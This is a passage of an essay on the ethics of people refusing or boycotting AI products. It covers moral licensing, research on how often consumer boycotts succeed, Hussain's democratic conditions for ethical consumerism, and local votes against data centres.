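Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether refusing AI changes how people behave elsewhere. The closest, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), is about choosing a greener chatbot. In it, 365 British participants chose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw energy labels, which gave the five-star chatbot an F and the three-star one a B. Of those who saw the labels, 39% chose the more energy-efficient chatbot, compared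 with 5% of those who didn't.

Choosing the efficient chatbot might have made people feel free to use it more. Of the 173 people who saw the labels, those who chose it sent a median of 4.5 prompts and the others sent a median of 4, and the prompts were about the same length. But the experiment was probably too small to detect a modest difference, and people who pick a green option may use AI differently anyway.

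Both chatbots secretly ran on the same model, yet people who chose the efficient one were less satisfied with it. They may have felt they were making a sacrifice when they weren't. If licensing depends on how virtuous people feel, the real size of the sacrifice may not matter much.

Bryant and Hancox's study of meat, *Licence to Kill?*, suggests a better test. They gave some participants the chance to sign a petition to restrict meat in public-sector catering, then asked everyone to pledge a meat-free week. Researchers could adapt this to AI by inviting half the participants to give up AI-generated pictures, then having everyone check a chatbot's report that contains deliberate mistakes. They should compare everyone who was invited, whether or not they accepted, with everyone who wasn't, because people who accept may already be more careful.

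### Refusing in public and in private

If Rotella and colleagues are right, someone who quietly stops generating pictures has little reason to worry about moral licensing, but an illustrator who announces the decision to the whole studio has more. Colleagues will then think the illustrator is principled, and the illustrator may rely on that reputation when giving them an unchecked report written by a chatbot.

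The experiments differ greatly from this case, though. Monin and Miller's students faced the second task minutes after the first, whereas someone may refuse image generators for years. People who know about a refusal may also watch for lapses and be quick to call them hypocrisy, which would encourage the illustrator to be more careful. An online announcement may reach thousands of people who never see how the illustrator uses AI at work, and the reputation explanation gives little reason to expect licensing in conduct that this audience can't see.

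The risk of licensing is also a weak reason to keep a refusal secret. Chan and Bowman both value refusal largely because it influences other people, which a secret refusal cannot do. The illustrator could tell colleagues about using the coding assistant as well as about refusing to generate pictures. The illustrator would then have less of an undeserved reputation to use as an excuse for laxity elsewhere.

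Even if licensing happens, it makes a refusal counterproductive only if the extra harm is greater than the harm avoided. We can't determine that from an effect size. Suppose the illustrator previously generated 50 pictures a month. On the electricity figures given earlier, that uses about as much as 600 text prompts, or roughly an hour of heavy coding with an assistant. One careless extra hour a month would cancel the electricity saving. But careless use of a chatbot for email doesn't undo a commission that has gone to an illustrator.

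### A cheap conscience

Donnelly and colleagues mention the idea that good deeds lead to licensing when they require no sacrifice and to consistency when they do. If so, the people who gave up least would be the most likely to behave badly afterwards, and the complaint about easy sacrifices would have some support from psychology. But Donnelly and colleagues say psychologists don't understand well when either effect occurs.

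The complaint doesn't need that support, because it is about people overrating what they have done. It doesn't apply well to Heiss, who doesn't treat avoiding pictures as making up for using coding tools. It applies better to someone on a flat subscription who stops making pictures and decides that they have now done their part for data workers. Those workers gain nothing from it, whereas a carbon offset is at least supposed to match the harm.

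That person has a reason to reconsider the subscription, but no reason to start generating pictures again. If avoiding AI pictures means an illustrator keeps one commission they would have lost, it does that much good whether or not the person feels too pleased about it.

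## Do boycotts work, and when may consumers use them?

Refusing to generate one magazine cover with AI may save one illustrator's commission, but no single refusal will make an AI company pay authors or give up a military contract. People who want those changes have to act together, and a boycott is one way to do so. Researchers have studied how often companies concede to boycotts.

### When companies give way

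Brayden King, who teaches management at Northwestern University, collected boycotts of American companies that five national newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. In his main result, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of 144 companies, or 37%, conceded to the boycotters' demands. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) gives a lower rate, about 25%, for King's later study of 133 boycotts.

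Some of these concessions were easy to make. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota badge on his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew it and promised to spend 35% more with minority businesses. It is harder for an AI company to retrain its models without the books it copied than for a carmaker to pull one advertisement.

King (2008) argues in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* that boycotts threaten companies mostly through the press. Companies conceded more often when newspapers covered the boycott heavily, especially if the companies' reputations had recently declined. Campaigners sometimes plan for this. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, boycotted Heinz over dolphins killed by tuna fishing, its director wanted people to link a wholesome food company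 with slaughtering dolphins. He didn't pretend that Heinz would lose much money.

King's evidence about sales is less direct than summaries of it suggest. He found that companies whose sales had already been falling were no more likely to concede, which is weak evidence about companies that lose sales because of the boycott. King also says, in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, that a typical boycott hardly affects revenue, because people keep buying out of habit and some boycotters, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers.

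Investors may still react to boycotts. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) used each company's past share price to predict how its shares should have moved on the day newspapers announced a boycott and the day after. On average, the shares did 0.43 percentage points worse than predicted, with a standard deviation of 3.62. If the results followed a bell curve, a boycotted company's shares would do worse than predicted about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if boycotts had no effect. With only 177 companies, an average that small could be due to chance.

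The Kellogg School reports that the share price fell a further 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Coverage may cause some of that fall, but newspapers also write more about companies that are already in trouble. Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but didn't affect the share price when a boycott was announced. These findings don't apply directly to companies without publicly traded shares, such as OpenAI when the QuitGPT boycott began.

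Companies can also respond to a boycott by trying to improve their image. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied 221 boycotts and found that companies talked more about their good works afterwards, particularly when the boycott got a lot of attention. An AI company under pressure over data workers' pay might announce a scholarship fund instead of raising their pay.

### The boycotts missing from the figures

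King could study only boycotts that reached a national newspaper. Imagine that campaigners call 1,000 boycotts and newspapers report 100 of them. If 37 of those 100 succeed, and only 2% of the other 900 do, then 55 of the 1,000 succeed. The rate for all boycotts is 5.5%, though a researcher who reads newspapers would find 37%. (The numbers other than King's 37% are invented.)

The sample may leave out some successes too. A company that gives in as soon as campaigners threaten a boycott may never appear in the newspapers, and nobody can count the companies that behave better because they fear one. King defends his method by arguing that a boycott nobody hears about is unlikely to disrupt anything. That is reasonable if you want to know which well-publicised boycotts succeed, but less helpful to someone deciding whether to start a boycott, who doesn't yet know whether newspapers will cover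 it.

Editors' choices also make it harder to tell whether coverage causes concessions. They may prefer campaigns with clear grievances and strong organisations, which might have won anyway. King allowed for the size of the group and several other differences, but couldn't allow for everything that makes a complaint persuasive.

Newspaper coverage may also have become harder to get. By 2017 King was wondering whether companies would do better to wait, since the public can't follow any one controversy for long. Boycotts of AI companies now compete with many others for attention. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars* analyses 30 campaigns against American companies between June 2025 and March 2026, and its list is incomplete.

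### What shoppers actually do

Newer studies use payment records, so they can test King's claim about sales. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) studied 116 controversial stands by companies on subjects such as racial justice and abortion. Their data came from a payment card company that handles about 20% of American consumer spending. They compared each company with thousands of others to estimate what people would have spent if the company had not taken a stand.

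Researchers inferred many people's views from their donations to campaign groups and charities. After a company took a stand that a quarter of consumers had heard about, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the company over the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The differences shrank but lasted at least a year. The company's total revenue rose by about 3% in the first month.

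Suppose that all of a company's customers responded as strongly as these donors, and let *x* be the share of its revenue that comes from opponents:

change in revenue = 19% × (1 − *x*) − 12% × *x*

The company loses money only if more than about 61% of its revenue comes from opponents. If three quarters did, it would lose roughly 4%. Most customers care less than donors do, so the real changes would be smaller.

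But Conway and Boxell found that companies usually choose stands that their customers like, so we can infer little from the average gain of 3% about a company whose customers hate what it has done. The figure also concerns public stands on social issues, and few people would buy more from a company because it underpays data workers.

Danye Wang and two colleagues found much weaker effects at over 500 companies between 2018 and 2020. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) reports that a shop often lost less than one visit a day after bad news about the retailer's social or environmental conduct, and that visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. The results may differ because Wang's study covered bad news in general, much of which shoppers may never have seen, while Conway and Boxell's 12% applies to a stand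 that millions of people had heard about.

A boycott can increase sales. In July 2020 the head of Goya, which sells Latin American food, praised President Trump, and many Latino leaders called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded by buying Goya products. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023) reports that sales rose by 22% for two weeks, though the increase had disappeared after three. Latino customers didn't buy less. Only 7% of households regularly bought Goya products and could stop buying them, but anybody could buy some in support.

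Someone who already pays a flat fee for ChatGPT can't support it that way without buying a bigger plan. But subscriptions aren't necessarily easy to boycott. Anna Tuchman, one of the researchers who studied Goya, also found that Spotify's subscriber numbers kept growing despite a boycott.

Customers who stay angry can seriously reduce a company's sales. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compares counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. It estimates that Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025 without Elon Musk's political activities. Other makers' electric and hybrid sales rose by 17% to 22% as buyers switched. This is probably the closest precedent for leaving OpenAI over its president's donations, but it wasn't an organised boycott.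 Neighbours can also draw conclusions about people from the cars they drive, while hardly anyone can see which chatbot someone uses.

### Montgomery

The Montgomery bus boycott, which Rutger Bregman used as a model of a narrow and easy campaign, was narrow at first but not easy. The organisers asked for polite drivers, Black drivers on mainly Black routes, and seating in order of arrival, with Black passengers still filling the bus from the back. The boycott lasted from 5 December 1955 to 20 December 1956. People walked, cycled and shared cars to get to work, and Black taxi drivers cut their fares to help.

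About three quarters of the bus company's passengers were Black, and nearly all of them stayed away, so it lost most of its fare income. It cut services and raised fares. In April 1956 it announced that its drivers would stop enforcing segregation, and the city went to court to make them continue. The boycott had pressured the company into changing its policy, but the company didn't have the power to grant what the boycotters wanted by then.

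The courts ended segregation on Montgomery's buses. Two months into the boycott, Black women who had been mistreated on the buses sued in federal court. The judges ruled in June that the segregation was unconstitutional, the Supreme Court upheld their decision in November, and the boycott ended when the order reached Montgomery. The lawsuit might have succeeded without the boycott, but the boycott kept tens of thousands of people involved during the case and drew national attention to their complaint.

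QuitGPT's organisers estimate that it directly caused about one in 300 of ChatGPT's paying customers to cancel, a far smaller share than joined the Montgomery bus boycott. King thinks that civil rights boycotts worked partly by hurting profits, whereas modern ones rely more on damaging reputations. A small AI boycott might therefore still work, but it is unlikely to succeed through the kind of financial pressure that Montgomery's boycott put on the bus company.

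A boycott's success also depends on who can grant its demand. An AI company can raise data workers' pay on its own. But if campaigners want to stop every company's AI from choosing military targets, persuading one company won't be enough, because the government can buy from another. They would need a law or a treaty, much as the bus boycotters in Montgomery needed a court ruling to end segregated seating.

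### May consumers settle political questions?

People who admire the Montgomery boycott may feel differently about other uses of consumer pressure. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether, if shoppers may press companies to treat animals better, they may also press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill or Wal-Mart not to sell books they find offensive.

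The philosopher Waheed Hussain argued in 2012 that customers who use their buying power to change society are doing something like making law, and so should respect democratic ideals. A rich person who bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor may get a good policy by a bad process, and Hussain thought that consumers could make the same mistake. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote six conditions that Hussain thought such consumers must meet. In outline:

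1. They don't deprive anyone of a basic liberty.
2. They aim at a reasonable idea of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process hasn't already dealt with the issue.
4. They decide what to demand in a representative and deliberative way.
5. They produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of law.
6. They raise awareness and, if necessary, try to get the issue onto the legislature's agenda.

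The conditions don't apply to people who only want to avoid complicity. If you cancel a chatbot for that reason, and not to change the company, you don't need to consult anyone. The conditions also don't apply to people who shop by price and quality, because Hussain thought markets need such choices to make people better off.

A campaign to stop an AI company from helping with mass surveillance could meet most of the conditions. It concerns the common good, and its demand could easily become a law. Condition 4 is harder to meet, because a few organisers usually write the demands and everyone else can only choose whether to join. Whether the campaign meets condition 3 depends on what counts as dealing with an issue. An elected government signed the Pentagon contract, but the legislature may never have debated the particular use that campaigners object to. A demand that executives stop donating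 to a politician also raises condition 1. The executives would remain free to donate, though their company would lose some business.

Montgomery is a difficult case for condition 3 because city and state laws required segregation, so officials had already dealt with the issue. Hussain could answer that the process wasn't democratic, since Alabama kept most of its Black citizens from voting. The same answer might apply to Kenyan data workers, who have no vote in the country where most of the large AI companies are based.

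Fink and Schubert think that Hussain's position makes too much depend on motive. By his account, an activist whose boycott breaks several of the conditions could escape criticism by ceasing to care about others and shopping only for bargains. They also point out that ordinary shopping changes society enormously. If thousands of publishers replace illustrators with image generators because it is cheaper, they transform a profession without consulting anybody, yet customers who boycott them to protect illustrators would have to meet all six conditions. Hussain's reason for the difference is that markets are generally beneficial, but that does little for the illustrators who lose work.

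Their other objection is that one purchase often changes too little to count as exercising power. This defends an individual boycotter better than a campaign, because organisers who hope to persuade a million customers can't claim that their action is too small to need justifying.

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, accept the word "vigilantism" and defend the practice. They treat threatening to withhold purchases from wrongdoers as one of many ways to improve the world, along with activism, volunteering and donations, but they expect consumers to question their own views and learn what others think. Matsuo (2023) disagrees with Hussain and defends a position called "constrained vigilantism". In *Consumption and Social Change*, Hassoun also rejects the claim that only democratic consumption is ethical.

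Suppose Congress passed a law allowing companies to train AI on any published book without payment, and novelists called a boycott. Under condition 3, they should lobby Congress instead. MacDonald and Barry's approach is more permissive of the boycott, provided the novelists have considered the opposing arguments. That seems right, at least if the novelists are asking for payment, because a democratic legislature can decide that something is legal without deciding that customers must support it.

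People whose aims you dislike are also free to boycott lawful conduct, so it is safer to adopt limits that everyone can accept. Beck (2018) suggests proportionality and transparency. Trying to ruin a company over one donation would probably be disproportionate, and a campaign that won't explain how it counts its supporters is not very transparent.

Campaigns that work through other businesses need particular care. Activists got companies to stop advertising on Bill O'Reilly's television programme over allegations of sexual harassment, and their boycott succeeded. But UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) warns that such campaigns can give advertisers control over what broadcasters dare to show. If AI campaigners got the big app stores to remove a chatbot, they would be inviting Apple and Google to decide which AI the public may use, and Google has a rival chatbot.

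A boycott may also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Consumer Responsibility and Obscurity* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2017) reports that when electronics companies avoided Congolese minerals, partly because they expected boycotts, militias in many areas switched from taxing miners to looting farms. Campaigners for data workers should therefore ask for better pay and make clear that they don't want the company to leave.

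### Why this company?

Defenders of a boycotted company often ask why campaigners targeted it when its rivals do the same things. Campaigners can answer that they chose it strategically, as tenants do when they picket the landlord most likely to give in, and that their choice doesn't mean the rivals are innocent.

The American car workers' union traditionally bargained with one carmaker first and then asked the others to match the deal. King's research supports using this strategy in boycotts, since those that succeed typically concentrate publicity on a single well-known company. Ethical Consumer, which supports boycotts, says other sports brands improved their practices after campaigners targeted Nike, possibly because they feared being next.

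Researchers disagree somewhat about which targets are vulnerable. King found that larger companies' share prices suffered more, and that companies with famous reputations attracted more coverage. In *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023), the marketing professor Yakov Bart says that boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power. But size isn't the same as market power, so a huge company with close rivals, like OpenAI, may be easier to hurt than a smaller one whose customers have no alternative.

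The strategic answer has limits. Campaigners who give it have to accept that the same criticism applies to the company's rivals. Graphika found that people's decisions to boycott depended more on how others interpreted and spread a company's actions online than on the actions themselves, so the target may be the company that people were already angry with. The answer also doesn't help someone who switches companies to avoid complicity in a wrong that both commit.

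### Voting against data centres

The biggest spenders have the most influence in a market, unlike in an election, where each person has one vote. The comparison people sometimes make between shopping and voting is therefore misleading for boycotts. The economist Milton Friedman, quoted in an article on an LSE blog, likened the market to proportional representation because each person can "vote" for the tie they want and get it. But businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue, so a few large firms could outweigh thousands of subscribers. A novelist who has never paid for a chatbot has no subscription to cancel, however much of their work went into the model.

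On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Voting avoided several difficulties of boycotts. Nobody had to give up a chatbot, find a better company or keep up a boycott for a year. A boycott needs customers to stay away to succeed, but a binding measure applies to a developer whether or not its customers care. The measures also gave a say to people who live near a proposed site and may never use AI. Because the measures are part of the democratic process, they meet Hussain's concern about bypassing democracy.

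Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results don't show that voters reject AI. Someone could vote against a data centre for those reasons and still use ChatGPT. The 41 places also weren't a random sample. Measures are more likely to reach the ballot where people are already upset, so the results may overstate opposition elsewhere, much as newspaper reports may overstate how often boycotts succeed.

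A developer that can't build in one town may build in another, perhaps one with a dirtier power supply or less water. Local measures can't prevent that unless enough places adopt them or a state sets common rules. Local measures also can't make a company pay novelists or data workers.
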